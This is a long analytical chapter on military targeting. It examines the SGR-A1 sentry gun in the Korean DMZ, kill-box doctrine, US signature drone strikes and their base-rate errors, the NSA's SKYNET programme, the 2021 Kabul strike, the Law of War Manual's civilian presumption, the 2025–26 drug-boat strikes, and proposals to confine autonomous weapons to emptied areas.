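The demilitarized zone (DMZ) between North and South Korea is a much stronger case for a sealed area. It is about 250 kilometres long, thousands of soldiers guard it, and Seoul is only 35 miles away. *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) describes the SGR-A1, a robot built by Samsung Techwin that South Korea reportedly first tested in the DMZ in 2010. Its cameras and heat and motion detectors can spot a person up to two miles away by day and one mile at night. It can issue a spoken warning, and its machine gun has a range of 800 metres.

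Samsung's engineers programmed the SGR-A1 to identify any human in the zone as an enemy. Myung Ho Yoo, who led the team, told an engineering magazine in 2007, "When you cross the line, you're automatically an enemy." Velez-Green accepts that the sensors cannot distinguish combatants from anyone else, but thinks this is not a problem in the DMZ. He says the zone is so heavily fortified that there are no civilians in it, and that most North Korean refugees have to go around it through China, Laos and Thailand. He would not put such a gun on the border between the United States and Mexico, where the vast majority of people who cross illegally are not military threats.

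This is a fairly honest way to restrict a machine to conditions it can handle, because soldiers do keep almost everyone out of the zone. Some civilians do live there, in the South Korean farming village of Daeseong-dong. People also occasionally cross. Brehm mentions a North Korean soldier who walked across and defected in 2015, and a South Korean civilian, wanted at home for assault, who crossed to the North in 2009.

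The defector is the difficult case. He is a soldier of the opposing army, so he fits the presumption built into the gun, but the law of war forbids attacking a soldier who is surrendering. The designers evidently saw that crossing the line does not settle whether a person may be shot, because they made the SGR-A1 able to recognise someone who drops a weapon and raises both hands. Human Rights Watch (2012) published a photograph of a test in which someone plays a surrendering soldier.

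The gun also checks for an access code, according to Military Periscope's *SGR-1 sentry robot*, an entry in a weapons database. It treats anyone entering the zone as an enemy, then uses voice recognition to check for the code. This should protect South Korean patrols, who know the code, but a defector or a lost farmer has to rely on the surrender detector or a human operator.

People disagree about whether there is always such an operator. Samsung has repeatedly said a person must authorise the shot. One of its managers said in the Tribune-Review's *Militaries growing use of ground robots raises ethics concerns* that the gun cannot fire lethally until a person activates a trigger or inserts a key. Human Rights Watch, which has campaigned against autonomous weapons, also says the robot fires only if a human gives the command. Gizmodo's *South Korea’s DMZ Sentry Robot Is Licensed to Kill* reported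 that a remote command centre controlled the weapons on a robot undergoing trials in the zone.

Velez-Green lists several reports that the gun can select and attack targets by itself while an operator watches and can switch it off. He also cites Yoo's remark that a human "should" make the ultimate decision about shooting, and infers that the gun must be able to make it. The inference is weak, because engineers also say "should" when they describe how a system works. Velez-Green concedes that nobody can be sure, and adds that Samsung could not admit to the capability even if it existed. This is a reason to discount Samsung's denials, but not evidence that they are false.

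The gun treats everyone as an enemy. If Samsung is right, it only raises an alarm, and a person has to look at the camera feed and decide, but if the other reports are right, it can kill someone before anybody intervenes. Velez-Green concedes that the operator would probably be too late to save the first people the gun wrongly attacked, though switching it off would prevent a larger massacre. He argues that the risk is worth taking because a faster defence deters an invasion. He cites no case of the gun firing at a real intruder, so neither its error rate nor its deterrent effect is known.

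Crossing a line is also weaker evidence of hostility than Yoo's remark suggests. Brehm cites court cases from the ceasefire line in Cyprus, which one man crossed to greet a Turkish guard and another to climb a flagpole. She also quotes an authoritative commentary on the Geneva Conventions, which says that even in camps where prisoners know they may be shot for crossing a "death line", "[f]ire may not be opened automatically."

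### The Gaza fence

In the 2000s Israel reportedly linked remote-controlled machine guns, ground sensors and drones along its border with Gaza to create "automated kill zones" 1,500 metres deep. Brehm takes this from articles in *Wired*. She also cites the Israeli human rights group B'Tselem, which reported in 2006 that the army appeared to have designated areas near the fence where soldiers could fire at anyone who entered.

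These are separate claims, and the second matters more. A remote-controlled gun has a soldier at the controls, so "automated" probably refers to detecting people rather than deciding to shoot them. But if the soldier's orders were to fire at anyone in the area, having a human at the controls would not have protected people much. The evidence for those orders is second-hand here, and the sources are quite cautious. Brehm writes "allegedly", and B'Tselem called it a "suspicion" in its own headline.

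Such an order is hard to defend if Brehm's account of the geography is correct. The zones were on the Palestinian side, and their boundaries were neither fenced nor clearly marked, whereas Baumgarten could claim that his minefields had fences and signs. Farmers had an ordinary reason to be there, since the land within 1,500 metres of the fence made up about 35% of the farmland in the Gaza Strip, according to B'Tselem.

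### What a kill box permits

American planners in South Korea and West Germany devised the kill box in the late 1970s, according to *Kill Box Update 2022* (Fillman and DeFore, 2022). They drew a grid over the map so that bombers, fighters, attack helicopters and artillery could coordinate their attacks quickly. Fillman and DeFore wrote for the Air Land Sea Application Center, which produces manuals that the American armed services share.

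The center's earlier history in *Kill Box Update* (David Neuenswander, Bielinski and Smith, 2008) describes how the boxes worked in the 1991 Gulf War. Ground commanders closely controlled all firing up to a certain line, and aircraft used the boxes to attack Iraqi ground forces beyond it. Scout aircraft found targets in a box and kept the attacking planes out of each other's way.

The history describes the boxes as "30 degree by 30 degree grids", but this must be a slip for 30 minutes of arc, or half a degree. It gives their length as 30 nautical miles, and one minute of latitude is one nautical mile. A box 30 degrees long would stretch for 1,800 nautical miles, a third of the way from the equator to the North Pole. The width shrinks away from the equator, so at 30 degrees north, roughly the latitude of Kuwait, it would be:

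30 × cos 30° ≈ 26 nautical miles

Each box would then cover about 780 square nautical miles, or 2,700 square kilometres, slightly more than Luxembourg. Nobody could plausibly claim to have cleared all civilians from an area that large, and the history does not suggest that anyone tried.

The rules changed several times, but in each version they concerned how friendly forces worked together.

| Version | The area | What it arranged between friendly forces |
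|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Half-degree box | Which aircraft attacked where |
| 2002–03 | The same box, which planners could divide into nine "keypads" of 10 by 10 nautical miles | While the box was "open", ground forces kept their shells and rockets below an agreed altitude |
| Blue box, 2005 | Usually drawn from a reference grid, but could follow terrain or be a circle | Aircraft could attack ground targets without further coordination with the headquarters that set up the box |
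| Purple box, 2005 | As for a blue box | Aircraft and artillery could both attack without that further coordination, usually with an altitude limit for the aircraft |

In 2003, an "open" kill box was one where a pilot could fly without being hit by an American shell. The word is easily misread to mean that everyone in the box was a target. Planners had labelled the entire theatre of operations as kill boxes and used them as map references, so a box that was not open could serve almost any purpose. A controller might send a plane to "kill box 18I" to refuel.

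This caused enough confusion that the first shared manual, in June 2005, separated kill boxes from the map grid. From then on, controllers were supposed to send aircraft to a kill box only to attack something. Some of the officers involved thought the name "too barbaric", but they kept it.

A kill box therefore waives a call to headquarters, and nothing in either official history suggests that it waives the duty to identify the target. That duty, positive identification, comes from the rules of engagement and the law of war, which a coordination measure does not replace. An Air Force major, Greg Defore, described the practice to *National Defense Magazine* in 2003, in remarks that Defense One's *When the Enemy Is Everywhere* quotes. Pilots had to identify a target visually and determine that it was hostile, he said, and a pilot could be completely sure that a vehicle was "not a friendly and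 still not engage", because it might be a food truck or a farm vehicle. (He is probably the Gregory DeFore who later co-wrote the 2022 history.)

Approval of a free-fire zone covered every target inside it, but approval of a kill box means only that planners have taken friendly aircraft and artillery into account. It gives the pilot no information about the people on the ground. Popular accounts that equate the two are therefore wrong about the doctrine. A 2008 proposal would have confined armed robots to kill boxes, but approval of a kill box would not by itself supply the judgement the robots lacked. Kill boxes are also different from the drone "kill zones" of the 2020s. Outsiders cannot check every detail of the current rules because the Air Land Sea Application Center's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Kill Box Planning and Employment* (2022) has restricted distribution.

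### Did practice drift?

A Defense One article accepts that early kill boxes required positive identification. It argues that this worked while the opposing army wore uniforms, but broke down once the United States was fighting insurgents who looked like everyone else. In later counterterrorism operations, the article says, the military could define someone as guilty afterwards simply because they had been inside a kill box.

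This is plausible and closely resembles what happened in Vietnam, but the article offers little evidence for it. In its main example, which is hypothetical, someone's phone calls trigger an alert on a Pentagon computer, analysts locate the phone, and commanders "might initiate" a kill box there and authorise soldiers to kill everyone inside. The article cites no strike, order or witness to show that this happened.

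The article also repeats a statement that there is no formal kill-box doctrine. That was out of date, since the first manual appeared in 2005 and the article quotes a letter from 2010. In the letter, Human Rights Watch asks President Obama whether his administration regards the whole world as a battlefield. That is a reasonable question, but the quoted passage does not mention kill boxes. The article's other main support is the French theorist Grégoire Chamayou, who compares targeted killing to hunting and imagines the prey carrying a "little mobile zone of hostility". This is a striking description of a policy, but it does not show what pilots were told to do.

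There is good evidence that practice departed from the manual for a mundane technical reason. Fillman and DeFore report that the software for issuing airspace orders never received the code for the new kind of kill box, so units relied on local workarounds for years. The manual writers did not realise until 2020 that units could not carry out some of the instructions with the equipment they had. Crews in different places may therefore have used kill boxes quite differently, but the documented differences are in how headquarters shared the boxes, not in whom anyone could shoot.

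The critics could argue more modestly that removing the call to headquarters to save time also removes someone else's chance to ask about a farmhouse next to the target. This risk exists even if every pilot follows the rules on identification, and it grows when the enemy doesn't wear a uniform. To show that people were treated as guilty just for being in the box, critics would need more evidence, including records of who was there during particular strikes, what the crew knew about them before firing, and how the military classified the dead.

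## Signature strikes: targeting by pattern, 2008–2026

A pilot over a kill box still had to work out whether the truck below was hostile. In the Central Intelligence Agency's (CIA) drone campaign in Pakistan, crews could watch people for hours or days and still not know who they were. From early 2008 the United States let crews fire anyway if the people fitted a pattern that officials associated with terrorism. This is called a signature strike, as opposed to a personality strike, which targets a specific, known person.

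### From a name to a pattern

In a personality strike, intelligence officers build a case against a specific person and then look for him, as they did with Anwar al-Awlaki, the American-born preacher whom the United States killed in Yemen in 2011. They may find the wrong man or kill people near the right one. In a signature strike, the crew infers who people are from what it sees on the screen, so one bad inference can make a target of an entire group.

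In *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes*, the policy analyst Micah Zenko traces the change to the last year of George W. Bush's presidency. Operators no longer had to confirm a militant leader's identity. They could attack a convoy that looked like those of al-Qaeda or Taliban leaders on the run if the risk to civilians seemed low. Bush loosened the threshold again that summer, and an official recalled that "if it seemed reasonable, you could hit it."

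Barack Obama inherited signature strikes and at first did not realise he was authorising them. When the CIA's deputy director explained that the agency could see a lot of military-age males but didn't necessarily know who they were, Obama answered, "That's not good enough for me." But he let the strikes continue in Pakistan, and in April 2012 he allowed them in Yemen. In public, his officials spoke only of strikes on specific individuals. Anonymous officials claimed the criteria had become tighter, but the only change Zenko could confirm was that the CIA had renamed the practice "terrorist attack disruption strikes".

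Zenko also argues that the first American targeted killing, in Yemen in November 2002, was a signature strike. That stretches the term, because an analyst had recognised the voice of Abu Ali al-Harithi, a known al-Qaeda planner, on a phone call from the car. But the CIA did not know who else was inside, and the missile killed five other men, including an American citizen. "If the women hadn't gotten into another car, we wouldn't have fired," one official said. The five were apparently considered acceptable losses because they were men, and no official ever presented evidence about most of them.

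Signature strikes soon made up the great majority of American drone attacks, according to the law professor Kevin Jon Heller. In *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes*, published in Opinio Juris, he cites a Reuters report that only 8% of the 500 "militants" killed between 2008 and 2010, or about 40 people, were senior enough for anyone to have known their identities beforehand. He also quotes a US official's claim that signature strikes had killed twice as many wanted terrorists as personality strikes. Whether that made signature strikes more effective depends on how many strikes of each kind there were. If signature strikes were four times as common, each would have killed half as many wanted terrorists on average.

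### Which patterns are lawful

An attacker can identify fighters who wear no uniform only by what they do. The law of war doesn't require an attacker to know a target's name, and in most wars soldiers never learn the names of the people they shoot at. A uniform is also a signature. If a drone crew sees four strangers aim a mortar at a village, making the crew find out who they are first would be absurd, and the delay would reward armed groups for dressing like farmers. Additional Protocol I also relies on conduct, since civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. An objection to signature strikes therefore has to be about which conduct counts and how well anyone can see it from the air.

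Heller (2013), in *'One Hell of a Killing Machine'*, took roughly this approach. He concluded that some signature strikes clearly respect the principle of distinction, while others violate it or need evidence that the United States probably did not have. The UCLA International Institute (2013) reported a lecture in which he set out two questions. Is the signature legally sufficient to make someone a target? Is there enough evidence that this particular person was doing what the signature describes? A strike is lawful only if the answer to both is yes. He had found some 14 signatures in use, and the lecture covered these:

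| Signature | Heller's judgement |
|---|---|
| Transporting weapons | Lawful, though merely being armed is not enough |
| Being in a known al-Qaeda compound | Lawful, but if the compound is mainly civilian, only while it is in military use |
| Being a military-age male in an area of known terrorist activity | Never lawful |
| "Consorting" with known militants | Never lawful |
| Travelling in a truck with other armed men in territory al-Qaeda controls | Never lawful |
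| "Facilitating terrorist activity" | Depends on what the person did |

The restriction on armed men matters because, as Heller noted, nearly all men in Yemen carry weapons. On facilitation, he would allow attacks on people who guide an armed group, gather military intelligence for it in enemy territory or bring it ammunition during fighting, but not on recruiters, propagandists, financiers or people who give fighters a meal and a bed.

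The UCLA report attributes the three "never lawful" judgements to a lack of evidence, but that explanation seems wrong for military-age males, at least. A drone crew can quite easily establish that someone is a young man in a dangerous district. Even when certain, this fact does not make him a fighter, so the signature fails Heller's first question before the second arises.

The facilitation category leaves the most room for disagreement. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual treats some acts that help an enemy "sustain combat operations" as direct participation in hostilities. The national security lawyer Loren Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department’s Law of War*, warns that this wording could cover civilians who work at an oil refinery that funds the enemy. An American official and Heller could therefore disagree about whether a man seen delivering fuel had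 become a target.

Even a good signature needs supporting evidence. Heller said that to show someone belongs to an armed group, analysts have to follow him over time and draw on intercepted messages and informants. But signature strikes mostly killed low- and middle-level militants, who rarely merit so much effort. The most controversial strikes took place in parts of Pakistan and Yemen where the United States was unlikely to have intercepts or informants. The government kept the signatures and the evidence secret, so outsiders could not check how often the evidence was inadequate.

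All of this assumes an armed conflict. Outside armed conflict, human rights law applies, and Heller concluded that it would forbid most of the signature strikes that the law of war permits. The United States maintained that the law of war governed all its signature strikes.

### Why an accurate test can still be mostly wrong

Suppose a district has 100,000 people, of whom 100 are fighters. A surveillance test identifies 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. These figures are invented and optimistic about the test's accuracy. The test flags 90 fighters, but it also flags 999 of the other 99,900 people. Fighters make up about 8% of the 1,089 people on the list, with about eleven innocent people for every fighter.

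The test performs poorly because fighters are so rare in the district. Used on a remote camp of 1,000 people that holds the same 100 fighters, it does very well:

| | District | Camp |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Fighters | 100 | 100 |
| Fighters flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Other people flagged | 999 | 9 |
| Fighters as a share of those flagged | 8% | 91% |

This is one reason a known al-Qaeda compound is a better signature than "military-age male in an area of known terrorist activity". Somebody has done most of the identification before the drone arrives, by establishing what the compound is.

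A second test would also help. If analysts rechecked the 1,089 people in the district using a different, equally accurate source, 81 fighters and about 10 other people would remain, so 89% of the list would be fighters. This works only if the second source makes different mistakes from the first. A trader who looks like a smuggler because he drives at night to remote villages will still look like one after analysts watch him for another week. An informant who knows him could clear him, but the United States mostly lacked informants.

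### SKYNET

Real numbers of this kind exist for one American programme. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications, tried to find al-Qaeda couriers from phone records. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces an NSA presentation from June 2012 that describes how analysts scanned about 55 million phones seen in Pakistan. They looked for people who used phones in a similar way to known couriers, especially in how they travelled, rather than for people who called those couriers.

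Other slides in The Intercept's *SKYNET* documents on the wider programme list some of the behaviour that interested the analysts, including receiving calls but not making them, frequently switching a phone off, and changing SIM cards or handsets too often. Couriers who fear surveillance do these things, and so do people with little money for calls and an unreliable electricity supply.

The analysts had only seven phones known to belong to couriers. They withheld one at a time, trained the software on the other six and a sample of ordinary phones, and checked whether it could pick out the withheld phone. At a setting that missed half the couriers, the software wrongly flagged 0.18% of the other phones. When the analysts added phones from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", the rate fell to 0.008%.

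Both rates are far lower than the 1% in the invented example, but the population is 550 times larger. A 0.18% rate would produce about 99,000 false alarms among 55 million phones, according to Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* A 0.008% rate would produce 4,400. If Pakistan had 1,000 such couriers (a guess for illustration), the better version would flag 500 of them, and about one in ten flagged phones would belong to a courier.

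Even the better rate, 0.008%, is uncertain because it rests on so few cases. The analysts measured it on 100,000 test phones, so it amounts to eight false alarms, and half of the seven couriers is three or four people. They also assumed that every randomly chosen phone belonged to an innocent person. If a few did not, some of the false alarms were correct detections.

The analysts were also encouraged that 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones were already under NSA surveillance, far more than chance would produce. But the top scorer among phones that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmed Zaidan, who worked for the television network Al Jazeera. The slide lists his identification number in a US database of suspected terrorists, so the analysts may have counted this as a hit. A reporter who travels to meet militants probably moves much as a courier does, and phone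 records alone do not show which he is.

In 2016 the technology site Ars Technica published a much more alarming interpretation, which Benton's *The NSA’s SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* summarises. The interpretation relied partly on the remark by a former director of both the NSA and the CIA that "we kill people based on metadata", meaning records of calls rather than their contents. The Intercept had also reported that targeting decisions could rest only on metadata and SIM card tracking.

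Those are reasons to worry about phone data in general, but they don't connect SKYNET's scores to any particular strike. The slides describe a search for couriers and mention no strikes. Reuters counted 500 militants killed in about two years, so nobody was firing at everyone on a list of 99,000. SC Magazine was sceptical of the claim about thousands of deaths. It quoted the statistician Patrick Ball, whose criticism Ars Technica had featured, as saying that the NSA had chosen a good algorithm. SKYNET's documented use is to suggest phones for analysts to examine. An error rate that would be indefensible for choosing whom to kill can be tolerable for this purpose, provided the analysts do examine the phones.

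### Counting military-age males

The New York Times investigation *Secret ‘Kill List’ Proves a Test of Obama’s Principles and Will* (Becker and Shane, 2012), published in May 2012, made signature strikes a public controversy. According to several officials, the administration's method for counting civilian casualties "in effect counts all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants" unless explicit intelligence cleared them after their deaths.

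"Military-age male" was old army slang. Colin Powell, who served in Vietnam before becoming Secretary of State, recalled that helicopter pilots there would fire in front of a suspicious-looking peasant of military age and shoot him if he moved. Officers in Vietnam had also used the same counting method, recording unidentified dead as enemies.

The White House did not deny the report. An anonymous official told ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, that it was "not wrong" to say the government assumed all fighting-age males in a house were involved if people there were known to be making explosives or plotting an attack. The official called such groups some of the most paranoid organisations in the world and said, "If you're there with them, they know you, they trust you".

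The official was defending something narrower than what the Times had reported, because a strike zone can include a road or a market as well as a bomb factory. The official's guess is reasonable for a bomb factory, but even there the official treated grounds for suspicion as a finding about each man inside.

Some critics overstated the report in the other direction. Gabor Rona of Human Rights First said that being a certain age in a certain place could now "make you targetable". The Times passage described how officials counted the dead, not how they chose whom to attack. A commenter made this point under *Signature Strikes*, Heller's post on Opinio Juris. *Signature Strikes* set the passage beside the words of William Calley, the lieutenant convicted over the My Lai massacre, who had demanded that someone prove the villagers were not Viet Cong. Another commenter warned against relying too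 heavily on unnamed officials' accounts of a document nobody had seen. Heller replied that until the government explained its position, people were entitled to take its officials at their word.

The count still affects targeting, because it removes the evidence that a signature is failing. Under the reported method, women, children and old men can be counted as civilians, but a younger man can be counted as one only if he is later cleared, which takes intelligence about who he was. In places with few informants, the same lack of intelligence that weakened the evidence before the strike also prevents anyone from correcting the record afterwards.

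Officials reported very few civilian deaths. In June 2011 John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, said there had not been "a single collateral death" for nearly a year. A senior official told the Times that the number of civilians killed by drones in Pakistan under Obama was in the "single digits." ProPublica compared this with independent estimates, based on news reports and other sources, which ranged from the high double digits for Pakistan alone to the high triple digits with Yemen and Somalia included. Even the lowest outside estimate for Pakistan was roughly ten times the official figure. Some CIA officials were also unhappy. One told the Times, "They count the corpses and they're not really sure who they are."

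The outside figures also have limitations. In 2014 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found that fewer than 4% of the people killed by the strikes in Pakistan were identified in available records as named members of al-Qaeda. That contradicts Secretary of State John Kerry's claim that the United States fired only at confirmed, high-level terrorists. But the rest were not necessarily civilians, since many fighters belonged to other groups and many people leave no public record. Noor Behram, a photojournalist who visited about a hundred strike sites in North Waziristan, estimated that perhaps one in every 10 to 15 people killed was a militant. Unlike most reporters, he had been to the sites, but he had chosen to concentrate on photographing children because editors would assume that a dead man with a beard and long hair was a militant. His impression may therefore not be representative.

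### The 2013 guidance and the Kabul strike

Obama tightened the written rules in May 2013. For strikes outside areas of active hostilities, his new guidance required "near certainty" that the target was present and that no noncombatants would be killed or injured. The target had to pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans, and capture had to be infeasible. A public summary also contradicted the reported counting method, stating that not all military-age males near a target are deemed combatants.

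The "near certainty" standard appeared to be a large improvement, since a list on which 8% of the people are fighters falls far short of it. However, the guidance did not limit strikes to named people, and it did not apply in Afghanistan, which the government treated as an area of active hostilities. "Near certainty" also describes how confident the decision-makers are, and their confidence can be mistaken.

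The clearest example came on 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Kabul. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport, and US forces had intelligence warnings of another attack involving a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in the city. A drone crew followed such a car for about eight hours. The driver stopped at a building the analysts suspected, collected passengers and loaded what looked like explosives. The crew fired when he pulled into a courtyard.

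The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. The building was its office, the passengers were his colleagues and the containers held water. The missile killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Reporters visited the house the next day and published the family's account of who had died. On 1 September General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, still called the attack a "righteous strike". The Pentagon admitted the mistake on 17 September.

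This was a military strike against what commanders believed was an imminent attack, not a CIA-style signature strike, but it relied on the same reasoning. The analysts didn't know who Ahmadi was and inferred it from his movements. Watching him longer made the error worse, because each ordinary stop seemed to confirm what they already thought. The Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, blamed execution errors, poor communication and confirmation bias, but found no violation of the law of war. He recommended having someone present whose job was to question the assumption that a target is hostile.

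The Pentagon did create something like that in 2022, when it formalised a programme called Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response, which placed staff in the regional commands. ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) describes how these staff gathered information about civilian life around possible targets and sometimes acted as a "red team" that argued against strikes.

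### A presumption in the Manual

The Defense Department reversed its position on the presumption of civilian status in July 2023, a change that bears directly on signature strikes. Voss quotes both versions of the department's Law of War Manual. Under the 2016 text, "no legal presumption of civilian status exists for persons or objects", and no rule stopped soldiers from acting on the information they had in doubtful cases. The 2023 text tells commanders that they "must presume" people are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

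Read literally, the presumption rules out the military-age-male signature, because age, sex and location are weak evidence of whether someone is a fighter. It also reverses the burden of proof in the reported casualty count, which classed a dead man as a combatant until intelligence showed otherwise. But the presumption governs decisions to attack and does not settle how officials must record the dead.

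Voss doubts that the new text will change much in practice. The old text already prohibited attacks on civilians based on "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations", so commanders needed some evidence under either version. Both versions rely on the commander's good faith, and the new one lets commanders consider the time available, the risk to their own forces and the military advantage. A commander who honestly believed that Ahmadi was carrying a bomb could have considered the presumption rebutted. Voss does think that starting from protection may have some psychological effect, which is plausible, since the analysts in Kabul had started from the opposite assumption.

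*DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) argued that the change went too far and could endanger both civilians and troops. In Articles of War, Nasu and Watts objected that the Manual, unlike the treaty, seemed to require soldiers to treat their entire surroundings as civilian until proved otherwise. They also asked whether a senior commander could rebut the presumption on behalf of individual soldiers. If so, a headquarters could declare everyone in an area hostile and leave the soldier with nothing to decide, much as approval of a free-fire zone did. The Pentagon's general counsel, Caroline Krass, stressed in Articles of War's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023) that commanders could still act "at the speed of relevance".

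Since then, the Pentagon has removed most of the staff who could have put the presumption into practice. In early 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked commanders about cutting the civilian-harm programme, and ProPublica reports that none of them favoured abolishing it. Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, warned that cuts would bring "an increased risk of target misidentification". Hegseth went ahead with the cuts, and the staff fell from just under 200 to around two dozen. According to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026), the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre also scrapped a records database while developing an AI assistant to speed up its work.

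On the first day of the war with Iran in 2026, an American strike hit a school in Minab and killed more than 100 children. Outdated intelligence was to blame, according to early reports on the military's investigation. Nobody has shown that a larger staff would have caught the error, though checking a building's current use was the sort of work the programme's staff did. In April a senior Pentagon official proposed restoring the programme with 70 full-time staff.

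### The drug boats

On 2 September 2025 the US military destroyed a speedboat in the Caribbean that it said was carrying drugs, and it has attacked such boats since. *The U.S. Military Targets and Destroys Alleged Narcotics Trafficking Vessels* (2026), a journal report, counted 22 strikes and 87 deaths by 4 December 2025. A year later, *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249* (Rios, Schmitz and Stiles, 2026) reported that at least 81 vessels had been hit. News organisations' totals differ slightly, and CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (2026) gave at least 248 deaths after a further strike in December.

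The US government used to treat drug smugglers as criminals. The Coast Guard stopped and searched their boats and detained the crews, using force only when it had to. The Trump administration instead declared, in notices to Congress, that the United States is in an armed conflict with drug cartels it has designated as terrorist organisations, that drug trafficking amounts to an armed attack, and that the people on the boats are "unlawful combatants".

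Just Security's *Legal Flaws in the Trump Administration’s Notice to Congress on “Armed Conflict”* explains that in a real armed conflict, a state may kill members of the enemy's forces because of their membership, even when they are at home and threatening nobody. The article calls the administration's claim of an armed conflict groundless. An armed conflict requires an organised armed group, with commanders who direct its members, and armed violence that is intense and prolonged. Selling drugs is not armed violence in this sense, though it kills a great many people. According to the journal report, international lawyers outside the administration overwhelmingly agree and consider the killings murder.

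The administration has also changed its description of the strikes when it suited. It treated them as acts of war to justify killing people. But US law limits how long a president can conduct hostilities without approval from Congress, and when that deadline approached, officials told Congress that the strikes did not amount to "hostilities".

Even in an armed conflict, the crew would be lawful targets only if they took a direct part in hostilities or had a continuous combat role in the group. Heller had concluded that even direct association with a known militant was never enough to make someone a lawful target. The test that Pentagon officials described to Congress was much easier to meet. They said they had to show only a connection to a designated organisation, even one "as much as three hops away from a known member". A hop is one link in a chain of contacts. If everyone has 20 contacts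 and none overlap, a single member has 20 people within one hop, 420 within two and 8,420 within three. Real contacts overlap, so the true number would be smaller, but it would still include many cousins, mechanics and fishermen.

It is unclear whether these are signature strikes, because the government has not published its evidence. After a strike on 30 November 2026 that killed six people, Southern Command, which runs the campaign, cited "confirmed intelligence" that the boat was trafficking drugs. According to Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026), the command otherwise said only that the vessel was a fast boat on "established narco-trafficking routes". It did not name the dead, give their nationality or say exactly where they died. The intelligence may be good, but a fast boat on a known route is a signature, and the military has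 not publicly shown that it relies on much more than that.

Supporters of the strikes argue that the crews are dangerous. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Drug Boat Strikes Spark Debate Over Legal Justification*, Charles Dunlap, a retired Air Force lawyer, set out the argument that traffickers intend to harm people because they want to create addicts. The article also mentions a theory, reportedly cited in the Justice Department's secret opinion, that cocaine and fentanyl could count as chemical weapons. Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued more practically that intercepting boats had not worked and that blowing them up would.

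These arguments are reasons to stop the boats, which the Coast Guard can do without killing the crew. The best defence of signature strikes was that nobody could safely approach a stranger in the mountains of Waziristan to find out who he was. At sea, a boarding party can search the boat, and according to the journal report, drug seizures by the usual method were running at a record pace in 2025. When the military sinks the boat instead, it also destroys most of the evidence of whether the signature was right.

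Relatives of two Trinidadian men killed in one of the strikes have sued the government in *Burnley v. United States*. Just Security's *Boat Strikes Syllabus Supplement* lists the main obstacles as the government's immunity from lawsuits and the doctrine that courts should stay out of political questions. Either could end the case before a judge considers who the men were.

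## The dispute over confining autonomous weapons to emptied areas, 2008–2026

In a signature strike, a person still looks at a screen and decides whether to fire. An autonomous weapon fires without that decision. Once someone has switched it on, it compares its sensor readings with a target profile, the set of readings its designers chose to represent a target, and attacks whatever matches. A profile can describe a tank fairly well but cannot describe a civilian, because the law defines civilians only as people who are not fighters. Some supporters of these weapons have therefore proposed using them only where there are no civilians.

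### The 2008 Navy report

In *Autonomous Military Robotics*, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) proposed an early version of the idea of confining autonomous weapons to emptied areas. The US Office of Naval Research had funded their study of the risks and ethics of armed robots. There was some urgency because Congress wanted a third of deep-strike aircraft to be unmanned by 2010 and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015, yet the word "ethics" did not appear in the Pentagon's 25-year plan for such systems.

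*Autonomous Military Robotics: Risk, Ethics, and Design* (2008) required only that a robot break the laws of war less often than human soldiers do. In one of its examples, a robot enters a building known to harbour terrorists just as a girl runs towards it, chasing a ball. A frightened soldier might shoot her, whereas a robot might hold its fire because it feels no fear. But the robot would still have to recognise that she was not an attacker, and some experts thought no machine could do this reliably.

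One way around the problem was to use combat robots only in areas of heavy fighting, "teeming with valid targets". Lin and colleagues cited the roboticist Noel Sharkey, better known as a critic of such weapons, for this suggestion. In these areas, which they called kill boxes, the rules of engagement would be looser and civilians could be "reasonably presumed to have fled", so the robots would not need to tell people apart.

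An American kill box does not loosen the duty to identify a target. The larger problem is that the proposal presumes civilians have left and does not say who would check. Heavy fighting gives civilians a reason to leave, but the old, the sick and people with nowhere to go often stay. In Vietnam's Song Ve Valley, the U.S. Army declared a free-fire zone because people had refused to leave.

The proposal also suggested that kill boxes could serve as a training ground where engineers would "test and perfect the machines". These tests would not show whether a robot could recognise a civilian if its operators presumed that everyone in the box was an enemy. When a semi-autonomous cannon malfunctioned in South Africa in October 2007 and killed nine soldiers, the failure was obvious because the dead were on the army's own side. If a robot in a kill box killed nine villagers, operators who presumed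 they were enemies would record nine hits.

Friendly troops would be better protected than civilians because they could wear a sensor that the robot recognised, while civilians would have to rely on the presumption that they were not in the area.

The same passage treats armed sentry robots more carefully. They could guard a perimeter if everyone knew that trespassers would be presumed to be enemy combatants, and if there were enough safeguards to stop, for example, a child from wandering in. In this view, the risk to a non-combatant would be about the same as from a guard dog. The comparison understates the danger of an armed robot, since most people survive encounters with guard dogs, but this version does at least require the operator to keep people out.

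### Aiming at the rifle

John Canning, of the Naval Surface Warfare Center, instead proposed that robots should target only weapons and leave alone the people holding them. A fighter might still get hurt if he held on to his rifle while the robot disabled it, but he would have had the chance to put it down.

Canning's idea is for robots to detect weapons instead of fighters, because weapons are easier to detect. Sharkey doubted that this was easy enough, and imagined a patrol robot mistaking a child's pointed ice cream cone for a weapon. A robot that never made that mistake would still encounter many people who carry rifles but are not fighters. Heller noted in his assessment of signature strikes that nearly all men in Yemen carry weapons. The law also allows medics to carry light arms. A shepherd with an old rifle would have to understand the need to disarm and do so in time.

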